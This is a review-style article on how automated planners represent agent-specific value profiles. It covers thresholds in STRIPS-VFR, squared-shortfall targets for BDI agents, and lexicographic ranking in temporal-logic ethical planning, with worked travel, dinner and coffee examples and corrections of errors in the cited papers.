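# Agent-specific value profiles in automated planning and action selection

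## Basic concepts of planning and value profiles

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that work out in advance a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. For example, a robot might plan a path through a building, or a travel assistant might plan a journey. Usually several plans reach the same goal but differ in things people care about, such as cost, comfort, safety or privacy, so choosing among them requires a standard for judging which plans are better.

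A *value*, in this literature, is a general standard of that kind, and a planner can apply values in two ways. It can judge every plan by one ranking or weighting of values for everybody. Or it can keep a *value profile* for each agent, a record of how much each value matters to that agent, and judge plans by the profile of whoever it is planning for. (The agent may be a person, an institution, or a piece of software acting for one of them.)

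### Planning problems and the STRIPS notation

A *state* describes the world at one moment, in practice by listing the facts that hold. An *action* has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an agent can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A *goal* specifies what must hold at the end. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that an agent can carry out in order from the initial state to reach a state that meets the goal.

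The usual planning notation goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program that Nilsson and Fikes (*STRIPS*, 1970) designed for a robot that had to push boxes and find its way through doorways. Each action in STRIPS has an add list and a delete list. When the robot goes from place *a* to place *b*, the planner adds "the robot is at *b*" to its description of the world and deletes "the robot is at *a*". The planner assumes that anything the action does not affect stays the same. An earlier system needed special axioms for this, including one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove after every step that a given box was still in its place.

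Later authors mostly use a simpler version in which facts are plain propositions, true or false. A planning problem is then a quadruple $\langle P, O, I, G \rangle$:

- $P$ is the set of conditions that can be true or false;
- $O$ is the set of actions, or operators;
- $I$ is the set of conditions true at the start;
- $G$ is the goal, a pair of sets: conditions that must be true at the end and conditions that must be false.

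Each operator is a quadruple $\langle x, y, z, t \rangle$. The conditions in $x$ must be true and those in $y$ false before the action can happen. The action makes those in $z$ true and those in $t$ false. Carrying out an action in state $s$ therefore removes the conditions in $t$ and then adds those in $z$, which produces the state $(s \setminus t) \cup z$.

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, give a small example with four conditions, $p_1$ to $p_4$. The letters have no meaning in the paper, but it helps to supply one. Let $p_1$ be "the kitchen is dirty", $p_2$ "there is food in the cupboard", $p_3$ "a meal is ready" and $p_4$ "the guests have their dinner". At the start $p_1$ and $p_2$ hold, and the goal is $p_4$. Two of the available actions are

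$$O_1 = \langle \{p_1,p_2\}, \{\}, \{p_3\}, \{p_1\} \rangle \qquad O_3 = \langle \{p_3\}, \{\}, \{p_4\}, \{\} \rangle$$

that is, cleaning up and cooking ($O_1$), and serving ($O_3$). The two-step plan $[O_1, O_3]$ runs like this:

$$\{p_1,p_2\} \xrightarrow{O_1} \{p_2,p_3\} \xrightarrow{O_3} \{p_2,p_3,p_4\}$$

Another action, $O_2 = \langle \{p_2\}, \{\}, \{p_3\}, \{\} \rangle$, is cooking without cleaning up. The plan $[O_2, O_3]$ ends in the state $\{p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4\}$. The guests have their dinner, but the kitchen is still dirty because neither action removes $p_1$, so it carries over from state to state.

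Both plans reach the goal, and plain STRIPS has no way to rank them, so the ranking has to come from outside the notation. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues observed in *No Pizza for You* (2017) that this is often left to the programmer, who orders the plans in a file or builds in a fixed criterion such as time or resources. That usually works for an agent with one type of task, but it works poorly for something like a care robot, which should make consistent decisions about one person's food, money and transport.

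### Grounding and profile

Lists of values usually come from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) treats values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: individuals' biological needs, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The ten values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security.

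Schwartz's ten basic values are arranged in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and values that tend to conflict, such as achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides. The number ten is partly a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) treat the circle as a continuum and divide it into nineteen narrower values. Someone building a planner can also choose how to divide the values, and will usually want something more concrete than either list. Cranefield and colleagues, for example, translate the abstract values into the user's health, wealth and sustainability before attaching them to plans.

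In Schwartz's account, people use values as standards for judging actions, and they rank values by relative importance. These two features matter most for planning. They correspond to how well a plan does on a given value and how much that value matters to the agent, which are easy to confuse. The *grounding* of the values is the rule that determines the first, and the value profile specifies the second.

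*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the grounding of values from the function an agent uses to combine them. For each value $v_i$, it defines a function $\mathcal{A}_{v_i}$ that gives every option $e$ a number, which is higher the more the option promotes the value. The grounding is the list of these functions, $G_V = (\mathcal{A}_{v_1}, \dots, \mathcal{A}_{v_m})$. Each agent $j$ has its own function $f_j$, which combines the $m$ numbers into one and so ranks the options.

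Their example compares two car routes on two values, efficiency and sustainability. The scores are negative because they represent costs, so closer to zero is better. The route through the city centre is quick but burns a lot of fuel in traffic, and scores $(-1.8, -2.0)$. The motorway scores $(-2.1, -1.2)$. These scores do not depend on the driver's priorities. If efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability to a driver, then $f_j(x,y) = 2x + y$, which gives $-5.6$ for the city route and $-5.4$ for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it scores worse on efficiency.

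Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. In the example, measuring time in units half as long doubles both efficiency scores. With the driver's weights unchanged, the totals become $-9.2$ for the city and $-9.6$ for the motorway, so the driver now goes through the city, even though neither the roads nor the driver's priorities have changed. "Twice as important" has no meaning until the scale for each value's score is fixed, so grounding and profile are separate but not quite independent questions.

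Models also differ in what they score. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score a whole route by adding up the scores of its road segments. Wyner and colleagues score single propositions ("the kitchen is dirty"), partly to identify which feature of an outcome is objectionable. Other formalisms attach values to the step from one state to the next.

Either the grounding or the profile can be common to all agents or particular to each, which makes four combinations.

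If both are shared, every agent gets the same verdict on the same plans.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same grounding of values for all agents but let value profiles vary between them. They assume that people in a given society agree well enough on what each value means in a given field, such as autonomy or beneficence in medicine, but differ in how much weight they give it. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in general. It is useful partly because comparing two people's weights makes sense only if both people mean the same thing by the value.

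The model by Wyner and colleagues has one function that returns how important a value is to a given agent, and another that returns the agent's assessment of a proposition on that value. Two agents can therefore share a value profile but disagree about an outcome because they assess it differently, or accept the same outcome despite having different profiles. An observer who sees only which outcomes they accept cannot tell whether their profiles or their assessments differ.

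In the remaining combination, agents share a value profile but ground the values individually. Imposing one ranking of values on everybody therefore does not by itself produce agreement about plans. For example, two colleagues may both put fairness above everything else and still disagree about a rota. One understands fairness as balanced give and take, the other as an equal distribution of work (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention both readings).

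### Three ways across town

In a small example, a traveller can cross town by taxi, by bus or on foot. Each plan has one score from 0 to 10 for comfort and another for thrift, with higher scores being better. All travellers accept these scores, which means that they share the same grounding.

| Plan | Comfort | Thrift |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 9 | 1 |
| Bus | 4 | 4 |
| Walk | 1 | 9 |

A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The taxi is Pareto-optimal because it scores highest on comfort, and walking is Pareto-optimal because it scores highest on thrift. The bus is also Pareto-optimal, because the taxi scores lower on thrift (1 against 4) and walking scores lower on comfort (also 1 against 4).

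This test eliminates some plans, such as a slow coach that scores 3 for comfort and 4 for thrift. The bus is as cheap and more comfortable, so no traveller who cares about both values would have a reason to prefer the coach. But the scores alone don't determine a choice among the taxi, the bus and the walk. That choice depends on how much comfort and thrift matter to the traveller, which a profile can record in three forms.

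A *threshold* is the lowest score on a value that an agent accepts. A traveller who insists on at least 3 for both comfort and thrift can only take the bus. (Wyner and colleagues call this number a "weight", but it is not a weight in the ordinary sense.) A *priority order* ranks the values, and the agent compares options on the higher-ranked value before considering the lower one. A traveller who puts comfort first takes the taxi, while one who puts thrift first walks. A *weight* is a number that multiplies a value's score before the planner adds the scores. A traveller who gives thrift twice the weight of comfort gets 11 for the taxi, 12 for the bus and 19 for walking, and so walks.

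A *universal value hierarchy* is a single ranking or weighting of values that a planner applies to every agent. A travel app that put comfort first for every user would send them all by taxi, even those who would rather walk and save the money. Wyner and colleagues present their model as an alternative, arguing that agents do not all share the same needs, point of view or priorities.

People can share a list of values and still rank them differently. Cranefield and colleagues, drawing on the psychological literature, hold that people have a common base system of values but differ in the priorities they give them. A planner could use Schwartz's ten values for everybody, with a separate ranking for each person. The term "value hierarchy" can refer to such a ranking, but Cranefield and colleagues also use it for a tree that links abstract values to concrete goals, such as serving a healthy meal.

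### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether planners should use individual value profiles is several questions, which need different kinds of evidence. Formal models show what a way of representing values can express. Arithmetic is enough to show that all three plans in the table are Pareto-optimal, and no experiment could change that result. Wyner and colleagues also wrote a small program that finds the acceptable plans in their four-condition example. It confirms that their definitions work as intended, but it isn't evidence that anyone has thresholds of that sort.

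Simulations can show whether a method works, for instance whether a program can recover an agent's weights from its choices, but the researchers have built these agents to have weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test their method on a simulated firefighting task and a simulated road network. They hypothesize that their model can represent the outcomes of human deliberation about values precisely enough, and leave testing it in real settings to future work. Experiments with language-model agents are also limited, since they can show only whether a system acts on a profile that somebody has given it.

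Only studies of people can establish whether they have reasonably stable value profiles that a questionnaire can measure. Even a perfect measurement would leave open whether the profile should determine the plan. If enough travellers put comfort first, the taxis will block the road for the bus, and deciding whether a planner should still follow those travellers' priorities requires an argument.

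## Thresholds and targets for each value

Thresholds are the easiest form of value profile to build into a planner because it needs only one number per value for each agent, and it checks whether an outcome reaches that number. Wyner and colleagues use these thresholds to filter what a STRIPS planner may do. They call the result STRIPS-VFR, after Value-based Formal Reasoning, their name for the theory behind the filter.

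### The filter in STRIPS-VFR

The model has two functions for each agent $a$. The value profile function $\theta_a(v)$ gives the agent's threshold for value $v$, and the grounding function $s_a(v,p)$ gives the score that the agent assigns to proposition $p$ on that value. Thresholds and scores use the same finite scale, which runs from low to high.

The agent accepts a proposition unless some value rules it out:

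$$A_a = \{\, p \mid \text{there is no value } v \text{ with } s_a(v,p) < \theta_a(v) \,\}$$

Wyner and colleagues use coffee to illustrate thresholds. A drinker with a low threshold for taste accepts both good and bad cups, while one with a high threshold sends the bad cups back. Raising a threshold can only shrink the set of things an agent accepts.

Under the definition, a proposition fails a value's threshold only if its score is *below* that threshold. Scores and thresholds can also be marked "?", for indeterminate. This mark lies outside the scale, and any comparison that involves it counts as false. A proposition marked "?" on privacy therefore passes any privacy threshold, and a value whose threshold is "?" rules out no propositions. This is sensible when a proposition has no bearing on a value, as with the colour of the bus and privacy. But if a designer also uses "?" for missing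 information, an app with unknown data practices would pass the strictest privacy test. A cautious designer would want separate marks for "irrelevant" and "unknown".

In the paper's first example, an agent has a threshold of 1 on a value Q and 2 on a value P. Wyner and colleagues suggest that these values could be privacy and law enforcement, but thinking of Q as thrift and P as hygiene is easier for the dinner example used earlier. The agent scores the four propositions as follows.

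| Proposition | Score on Q (threshold 1) | Score on P (threshold 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ (the kitchen is dirty) | 2 | 1 | rejected |
| $p_2$ (there is food in the cupboard) | 2 | 2 | accepted |
| $p_3$ (a meal is ready) | 3 | 2 | accepted |
| $p_4$ (the guests have their dinner) | 1 | 3 | accepted |

The dirty kitchen fails on P, and passing Q by a wide margin cannot make up for that. The guests' dinner barely passes on Q, which is enough.

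The sentence accompanying the example in the paper wrongly describes the agent as having high requirements on Q and lower ones on P. The table and the program both use 1 for Q and 2 for P, and the definition implies that a higher threshold is a higher requirement. Wyner and Zurek follow the definition in a related paper, *On Legal Teleological Reasoning*, where they describe a threshold of 3 as a high requirement and 1 as a low one. If the two thresholds in the example were swapped, $p_1$ would pass and $p_4$, the goal of the whole plan, would fail.

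Wyner and Zurek apply the same filter to judges, using *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a waitress sued after a bottle exploded in her hand. Judge A has a threshold of 3 for individual responsibility and 1 for the public good, while Judge B has thresholds of 2 and 3. Both accept that the manufacturer should pay compensation, but on different grounds. Judge A accepts that the company had control of the bottle when the alleged negligence took place. Judge B rejects that ground and accepts that manufacturers are better prepared to bear the costs of injury.

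The judges differ in both scores and thresholds, and swapping their scores shows which difference produces the disagreement. On the company's control of the bottle, the difference in thresholds is enough to explain it. Judge B requires 3 for the public good and would reject the proposition even with Judge A's score of 2. On the costs of injury, both scores and thresholds matter. Judge B gives the proposition 2 for responsibility and requires 2, so Judge B would reject it with Judge A's score of 1. Judge A requires 3 and would still reject it with Judge B's score of 2. Wyner and Zurek intend the model to describe how judges behave, but they chose these numbers to show the mechanism and did not estimate them from judges' opinions.

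### Goals, actions and inherited facts

In STRIPS-VFR, an agent's goal may only require propositions that are in its accepted set $A_a$ and can all be true together. The agent may also only use actions whose add list contains only accepted propositions, written $z \subseteq A_a$ for an action $\langle x, y, z, t \rangle$. This second rule does not restrict an action's preconditions or what it makes false.

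In the dinner example, $A_a = \{p_2, p_3, p_4\}$, and the three actions introduced earlier all satisfy the rule. Cooking, with or without cleaning up, adds $p_3$, and serving adds $p_4$. Wyner and colleagues then introduce a fourth action:

$$O_3' = \langle \{p_3\}, \{\}, \{p_1,p_4\}, \{\} \rangle$$

This amounts to serving dinner while making a mess of the kitchen. Plain STRIPS can use $O_3'$ to reach the goal, but STRIPS-VFR cannot because the action adds $p_1$.

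The filter does not remove the initial mess. The plan $[O_2, O_3]$, which is to cook without cleaning up and then serve, adds only accepted propositions, and $p_1$ carries over by inertia, as in plain STRIPS. Wyner and colleagues call the final state subideal, but their program still returns this plan as one of two ethical plans.

The rule has an odd consequence that they do not discuss. Take the plan $[O_1, O_3']$, in which the cook cleans up first and then makes a new mess while serving:

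$$\{p_1,p_2\} \xrightarrow{O_1} \{p_2,p_3\} \xrightarrow{O_3'} \{p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4\}$$

This plan ends in the same state as $[O_2, O_3]$, yet STRIPS-VFR forbids it and allows $[O_2, O_3]$. Wyner and colleagues present the model as a form of consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that judge acts by their consequences. But the rule separates two plans with the same final consequences by whether the agent caused the mess or merely left it. It would also forbid making a mess that a later step cleans up.

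Wyner and colleagues offer a stricter rule about inherited facts, which requires any action with an unacceptable proposition among its preconditions to delete that proposition. Cleaning up and cooking ($O_1$) passes because it requires $p_1$ and deletes it, while a variant that required $p_1$ without deleting it would fail. But $O_2$ and $O_3$ do not have $p_1$ among their preconditions, so both pass even though the guests still eat next to a dirty kitchen. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning may be only partial.

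The goal offers a more reliable way to get a clean kitchen. In the example, the goal's list of conditions that must be false is empty. If it contained $p_1$, the plan $[O_2, O_3]$ would no longer reach the goal. An agent could also add everything it finds unacceptable to the list. Wyner and colleagues call removing everything unacceptable the "totalitarian" option and ignoring inherited faults the "liberal" one, and they leave the choice to whoever builds the model. Under the totalitarian option, an agent will have no plan if its world contains even one fault that no action can repair.

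### What the filter leaves undecided

Thresholds do not always select a single plan. Of the three ways across town, the taxi scores (9, 1) for comfort and thrift, the bus (4, 4) and the walk (1, 9), so thresholds of (3, 3) leave only the bus. With (5, 5), no plan passes, and the filter does not show which comes closest. With (1, 1), all three pass, and the filter does not rank them. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between acceptable plans to future work.

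A filter can also keep a plan that nobody should choose. The slow coach, at (3, 4), passes thresholds of (3, 3) although the bus beats it. But for any Pareto-optimal plan, barring ties, there is a set of thresholds that only that plan passes. The plan's own scores will work as thresholds, since any other plan that passed would have to be at least as good on every value. Thresholds of (9, 1) leave only the taxi, (4, 4) only the bus and (1, 9) only the walk. A traveller would have to know the scores beforehand to set thresholds this way.

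This example also simplifies matters by scoring whole plans, whereas STRIPS-VFR scores propositions one at a time and so cannot account for costs that build up. Five small purchases may each meet the threshold for thrift but together empty the traveller's account.

Wyner and colleagues describe an agent's threshold as the importance of the value to that agent, but the filter excludes a proposition that fails a threshold of 1 just as it excludes one that fails a threshold of 3. Someone may set a high threshold for coffee and a low one for privacy, yet care far more about privacy. The thresholds therefore do not rank values, either for one person or for everyone. They also do not have to differ between people. A planner could apply (3, 3) to every traveller, just as a safety regulation sets one minimum for everybody.

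Wyner and colleagues suggest that two agents can cooperate if every proposition in the intermediate and final states is acceptable to both. If two travellers agree on the scores, this means using the higher of their two thresholds for each value. A traveller with thresholds of (4, 1) accepts the taxi and the bus, and one with (1, 4) accepts the bus and the walk, so they can share only the bus. Adding more travellers may reduce the shared options but cannot increase them.

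Thresholds take little work to specify, but scores take much more, since an agent with ten values and a hundred propositions needs ten thresholds and a thousand scores. The problem is common in this literature. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 articles and found that complexity was the most common limitation. They also noted a lack of realistic scenarios and data for comparing the methods, which is also true of STRIPS-VFR, with its four propositions.

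### Earlier threshold models

Zurek, one of the three researchers behind STRIPS-VFR, had already used thresholds in a 2017 article, *Goals, Values, and Reasoning*. Zurek and Mokkas (2021) restate that model in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* with the example of John, a thirsty man in a bar who wants at least a certain level of both happiness and frugality. Staying thirsty gives him too little happiness, and two lagers cost too much. One lager satisfies both thresholds, so he orders one.

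Zurek calls a set of minimum levels an *abstract goal*, and an action that reaches them all a *material goal*. Unlike in STRIPS-VFR, the agent can derive its concrete goal from the thresholds, so nobody has to specify it. Zurek also allows goals in which the agent maximises one value and keeps the others above their minimum levels, which narrows the choice when too many plans are acceptable. A traveller with thresholds of (1, 1) who wants as much comfort as possible takes the taxi. If that traveller raises the threshold for thrift to 3, the taxi no longer qualifies and the bus is the most comfortable plan left.

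The 2017 model used no numbers. A designer had to state which of two situations promotes a value more, and which combinations of levels the agent prefers to which others. Zurek and Mokkas consider the number of these statements a serious disadvantage, and they replace the levels with numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Their shorter paper, Zurek and Mokkas, in *Modeling value-based reasoning for autonomous agents*, also has a rule for choosing between options that all meet the thresholds, which is to take the one with the higher combined level. For two values with levels $a$ and $b$, the combined level is

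$$a + b - ab$$

In one example, an evening at home scores 0.5 for productivity and 0.4 for saving money, for a combined score of 0.7. A party scores 0.6 for fun and 0.4 for seeing friends, for a combined score of 0.76, so the agent goes to the party.

This formula favours options that do very well on one value. If the travel scores are divided by ten and not otherwise adjusted, the taxi and the walk both get 0.91 and the bus gets 0.64. A traveller with thresholds of (1, 1) would then rank the taxi and the walk equally, well above the bus. Thresholds of (3, 3) rule out both, so the same traveller takes the bus. The thresholds can therefore overturn the ranking, and a designer who sets them slightly too high or too low will get very different advice.

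Zurek and Mokkas also let a value's contribution depend on its current level. They argue that constant weights are a poor model of people. In their example, a phone battery at 50 per cent contributes 0.5 to the assessment and one at 20 per cent contributes only 0.02, while extra charge above 45 per cent makes little difference. The effect resembles a gradual threshold.

Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, use thresholds to decide which value an agent attends to next. Each agent has a set of imaginary water tanks, one for each of Schwartz's values. A tank holds between 0 and 100 units and loses 5 at every time step, and actions that serve the value refill it. If $\lambda$ is the level of the tank and $\tau$ the agent's threshold, the priority of the value is

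$$100 \times \frac{\tau - \lambda}{\tau}$$

Suppose two villagers both have 40 units in the tanks for power and universalism. The first has thresholds of 80 for power and 30 for universalism, which gives priorities of 50 and −33, so this villager looks for something that serves power. The second has thresholds of 20 and 70. The priorities are then −100 and 43, and universalism comes first. (Heidari and colleagues print a selection formula that takes the lowest priority, but their text has agents serve the highest.)

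The agent then sets aside all actions that do not promote the chosen value and chooses among the rest using considerations such as goals or social norms. An action that promotes the chosen value remains available even if it does badly on another, whereas STRIPS-VFR would exclude it. Heidari and colleagues also restrict which profiles an agent can have. With their settings, the thresholds of two opposite values on Schwartz's circle must add up to between 90 and 110. An agent with a threshold of 70 for universalism must have one between 20 and 40 for power, so no agent in the model can care a great deal about both.

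Heidari and colleagues tested the model on a simulated fishing village in which residents choose jobs, organise events and donate money. The power-oriented run had thresholds of 80 for power and 30 for universalism, and the universalist run had 20 for power and 70 for universalism. In the universalist village, the number of fishers was almost always at its maximum, because fishing counted as a way of being close to nature. The power-oriented village had fewer fishers, so the fish factory had fewer vacancies and more people worked outside the village. The effect on the factory is interesting because nobody wrote it into the villagers' profiles. Still, the researchers decided in advance which jobs serve which values, and they report a single set of thresholds for each run. The simulation shows that thresholds can shape a whole community, but it does not test whether residents are better served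 by varied profiles or a common one.

### Targets in place of strict limits

Cranefield and colleagues replace the strict limit with a target. An option that misses the target stays available but incurs a penalty that grows with the shortfall. They developed this method for *belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents*. A BDI agent is a program that stores facts about its surroundings, has goals, and selects plans that suit the current situation from a ready-made library. Usually several plans are suitable, and the agent uses the value profile to choose between them.

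Each value $v$ has a target $T(v)$ and a current level of satisfaction $S(v)$, measured on the same scale. Plans raise or lower the satisfaction, and it decays over time if nothing serves the value. The *salience* $\mathrm{sal}(v,g)$ is a number for how much the value matters to the goal $g$ at hand. The planner looks for the plan that minimises

$$\sum_{v} \mathrm{sal}(v,g) \times \big(\max\{T(v) - S(v),\, 0\}\big)^2$$

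$S(v)$ must include the plan's effects, since otherwise every plan would get the same total. Because of the maximum, exceeding a target does not improve the total. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones.

Suppose our traveller has targets of 10 for comfort and thrift, starts from zero on both and gives them equal salience. The taxi misses the targets by 1 and 9, the bus by 6 and 6, and the walk by 9 and 1:

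- taxi: $1^2 + 9^2 = 82$
- bus: $6^2 + 6^2 = 72$
- walk: $9^2 + 1^2 = 82$

The traveller takes the bus because the shortfalls are squared. Without squaring, they add up to 12 for the bus and only 10 for each of the others. Targets also give an answer where thresholds gave none. With targets of (5, 5), the squared shortfalls add up to 16 for both the taxi and the walk and 2 for the bus, so the traveller takes the bus even though it reaches neither target.

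Suppose the targets are 10 again, but the traveller took a taxi yesterday and still has 6 points of comfort left. Another taxi ride would take comfort well past its target, which brings no benefit, and leave thrift 9 points short, for a total of $9^2 = 81$. The bus scores 36 and walking scores $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, the lowest total, so the traveller walks today. Cranefield and colleagues wanted this kind of balance over time. Their example is a man trying to lose weight who eats cake on his birthday, but would do well to walk to the shop to buy it.

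The traveller's targets did not change between the two journeys. Two people with identical targets and saliences can therefore receive different plans on the same day if their recent histories differ. Even a planner that used one set of targets for everybody would give varied advice, so varied advice does not show that a planner uses individual profiles.

For simplicity, Cranefield and colleagues keep the targets constant over the agent's life and assume that someone supplies the salience for each goal. They also require that two opposing values are not both important at the same time. They leave the exact form of the decay open.

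### The meal case

The main example in *No Pizza for You* is a care robot that has to get a meal for its user. It can make toast, defrost a frozen meal, or get pizza from a local company or a multinational. The four values are desire (what the user feels like eating), health, wealth and sustainability. All have a target of 100 and equal salience, and their current levels are 110, 50, 80 and 20, respectively. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is the local pizza.

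Their formula does not give that result. The table shows the paper's figures for how each meal changes the four values, and the total the formula gives when every salience is 1. Lower totals are better.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
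| Multinational pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal, for instance, brings the levels to 120, 60, 73 and 35. The shortfalls are 0, 40, 27 and 65, and their squares add up to 6,554. The local pizza comes third and does worse than no meal, for which the sum is 9,300.

The listed changes agree with the diagram in which Cranefield and colleagues attach effects to each step, so an error in the list seems unlikely to be the explanation. Choosing the local pizza adds 20 to desire, fetching it takes 20 from wealth, and eating it takes 5 from health. In good weather the trip is on foot, which adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability. In bad weather it is by car, which adds 7 to sustainability. If good and bad weather are equally likely, the average change is −3 for health and +8.5 for sustainability, as in the table. The totals for the other three meals also match.

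Under this formula, no set of positive saliences can put the local pizza first in the situation described. Desire starts at 110, above its target, so the pizza's one advantage over the frozen meal does not count. The frozen meal is better on health, wealth and sustainability.

Cranefield and colleagues report three further results in less detail. When all four values are equally important, they find the frozen meal best. The formula gives the same result if all levels start at 50, with 7,674 for the frozen meal and 9,126 for toast, the runner-up. When wealth overrides everything else, they report that toast wins, as it should, because it is the cheapest. When wealth is somewhat more important and sustainability does not matter, they report the multinational pizza as best, but they don't give the levels needed to check this. The frozen meal is cheaper than that pizza, so a concern for wealth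 cannot by itself put the pizza ahead, and desire would have to count for a good deal too.

Three of the four researchers returned to the subject with a new colleague. *Why Bad Coffee?*, an extended abstract by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, builds on the 2017 model but uses a different example and does not correct the meal case. Neither text explains the mismatch, and its cause is unknown. Anyone can still apply the formula by hand, but the meal case does not support the claim that the 2017 program chose the plan the formula recommends. The program reached its answer in about a quarter of a second, which is some evidence that a constraint solver can handle problems of this size quickly.

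### Valuings and explanations

Winikoff and colleagues study how an agent can explain its choice afterwards. They draw on Malle, who holds that people explain their actions with three kinds of reasons: beliefs, desires and *valuings*. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. The formal model represents a valuing as a preference for one option over another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses valuings in the same sense.

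In the example, an academic named Jo needs coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a machine in her office that makes good coffee, and a shop some distance away sells very good coffee. Jo cares most about quality, then money, then distance. If Jo goes to the shop, the program builds an explanation from up to three parts: the condition that made the shop possible (Jo had money), the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was not in her office), and the preference for the shop over whatever was still available (the kitchen).

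Winikoff and colleagues tested such explanations in two studies. In the first, 109 online crowdworkers each ranked five explanations of Jo's behaviour. They preferred the one that combined valuings with beliefs and the one that gave a specific comparison, for example that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In two of the three groups, the combination did better than the comparison alone. In the second study, about a software personal assistant, valuings were more strongly associated with a high ranking than beliefs, desires or links between actions were. Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* likewise reports from a survey that people tend to prefer explanations with valuings, and adds that explanations with a single factor are too short. Both researchers also wrote up the second study, so this may not be separate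 evidence.

These studies of people concern explanations. The participants did not say whether Jo had made the right choice, and the researchers chose Jo's preferences. The results give a designer a reason to record an agent's values in a form the program can report, but no reason to prefer thresholds to targets or individual profiles to a common one.

Wyner and colleagues considered the orderings that valuings require but left them out of STRIPS-VFR because they thought the orderings would make the model much more complex. As a result, the model can use a threshold for quality to rule out the kitchen coffee in Jo's problem, but not to choose between Ann's machine and the shop when Ann is in her office and Jo has money.

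## Ranked values and a shared hierarchy

When several plans meet the thresholds, a planner can use a priority order to choose between them. Planners usually apply the order by *lexicographic comparison*, which is named after the way dictionaries order words. Dictionaries order words by their second letters only when the first letters are the same, and a planner compares plans on a lower-ranked value only when they tie on every value above it.

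In the travel example, an agent that ranks comfort first takes the taxi, and one that ranks thrift first walks. Neither takes the bus, which is a compromise between the two values, because lexicographic comparison always selects a plan that no other plan beats on the top value.

### Values as formulas about time

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, use lexicographic comparison for values that a plan either satisfies or violates. They write each value as a formula of *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators about time to ordinary true-or-false logic. The two most useful are "always", written $G$, and "eventually", written $F$. In a shorter version of the paper, Grandi and colleagues illustrate them with the values that nobody should harm humans and that somebody should walk the dog:

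$$G\,\neg\text{harmed} \qquad F\,\text{walked}$$

A plan violates the first value if a human comes to harm at any point, even if they have recovered by the end. It satisfies the second if the walk happens at some point. (The papers leave a negation out of the definition of "always", so the printed formula means "never". The correct version is $G\varphi = \neg(\top\, U\, \neg\varphi)$, where $U$ stands for "until" and $\top$ for something that is always true.)

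Another operator, $X$, means "at the next step" and can express values such as closing the outside doors immediately after opening them in cold weather. The threshold filter in STRIPS-VFR cannot express this, because it accepts or rejects "the door is open" once and for all.

An *ethical planning domain* is a triple $(\gamma, s_0, \overline{\Omega})$, where $\gamma$ describes what each action does and $s_0$ is the initial state. The *value base* $\overline{\Omega} = (\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_m)$ ranks sets of values by priority, with $\Omega_1$ the highest, $\Omega_2$ the next highest, and so on. Actions are deterministic in this model, so a plan produces exactly one sequence of states, and the planner can check every formula against it.

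The ranking matters when no plan satisfies every value, a situation Grandi and colleagues call a *moral conflict*. Suppose a robot must either kill a human or leave a door open. Each choice satisfies one of the robot's two values, so without a ranking neither is better than the other.

Several values can share a level, so the planner also needs a rule for comparing plans within a level. Grandi and colleagues give two:

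- *By inclusion*, the planner finds the first level at which the two plans satisfy different sets of values. A plan is better if its set contains everything in the other plan's set and something more. If neither set contains the other, the plans are incomparable, and the planner ignores the levels below.
- *By number*, the planner counts the satisfied values at each level, and the first level with different counts decides.

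Suppose a traveller on a wet morning has three top-level values: arriving by nine, staying dry and keeping to a budget. The second level has one value, seeing the river on the way.

| Plan | Top level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | on time, dry | none |
| Bus | dry, within budget | river |
| Walk | within budget | river |

Both rules rank the bus above the walk, because the bus also keeps the traveller dry. Inclusion does not rank the taxi against the walk, since each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, but counting ranks the taxi higher by two values to one. Inclusion does not rank the taxi against the bus either. Counting produces a tie between them at the top level, and the bus then wins because of the river.

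Counting never contradicts inclusion, because a set that contains another set and something more also has more members. But counting also ranks sets that inclusion cannot compare, and those rankings depend on how finely the designer divides the values. If the designer splits "within budget" into two values, a cheap fare and enough money left for lunch, the walk ties with the taxi at two each and then wins because of the river, even though the traveller's priorities have not changed.

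The model also ranks an agent's own goals among its values. A number $\mu$, the *degree of morality*, sets the level of the goals, so a higher $\mu$ puts more values ahead of them. In the main example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds somebody in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to arrive and to arrive without delay.

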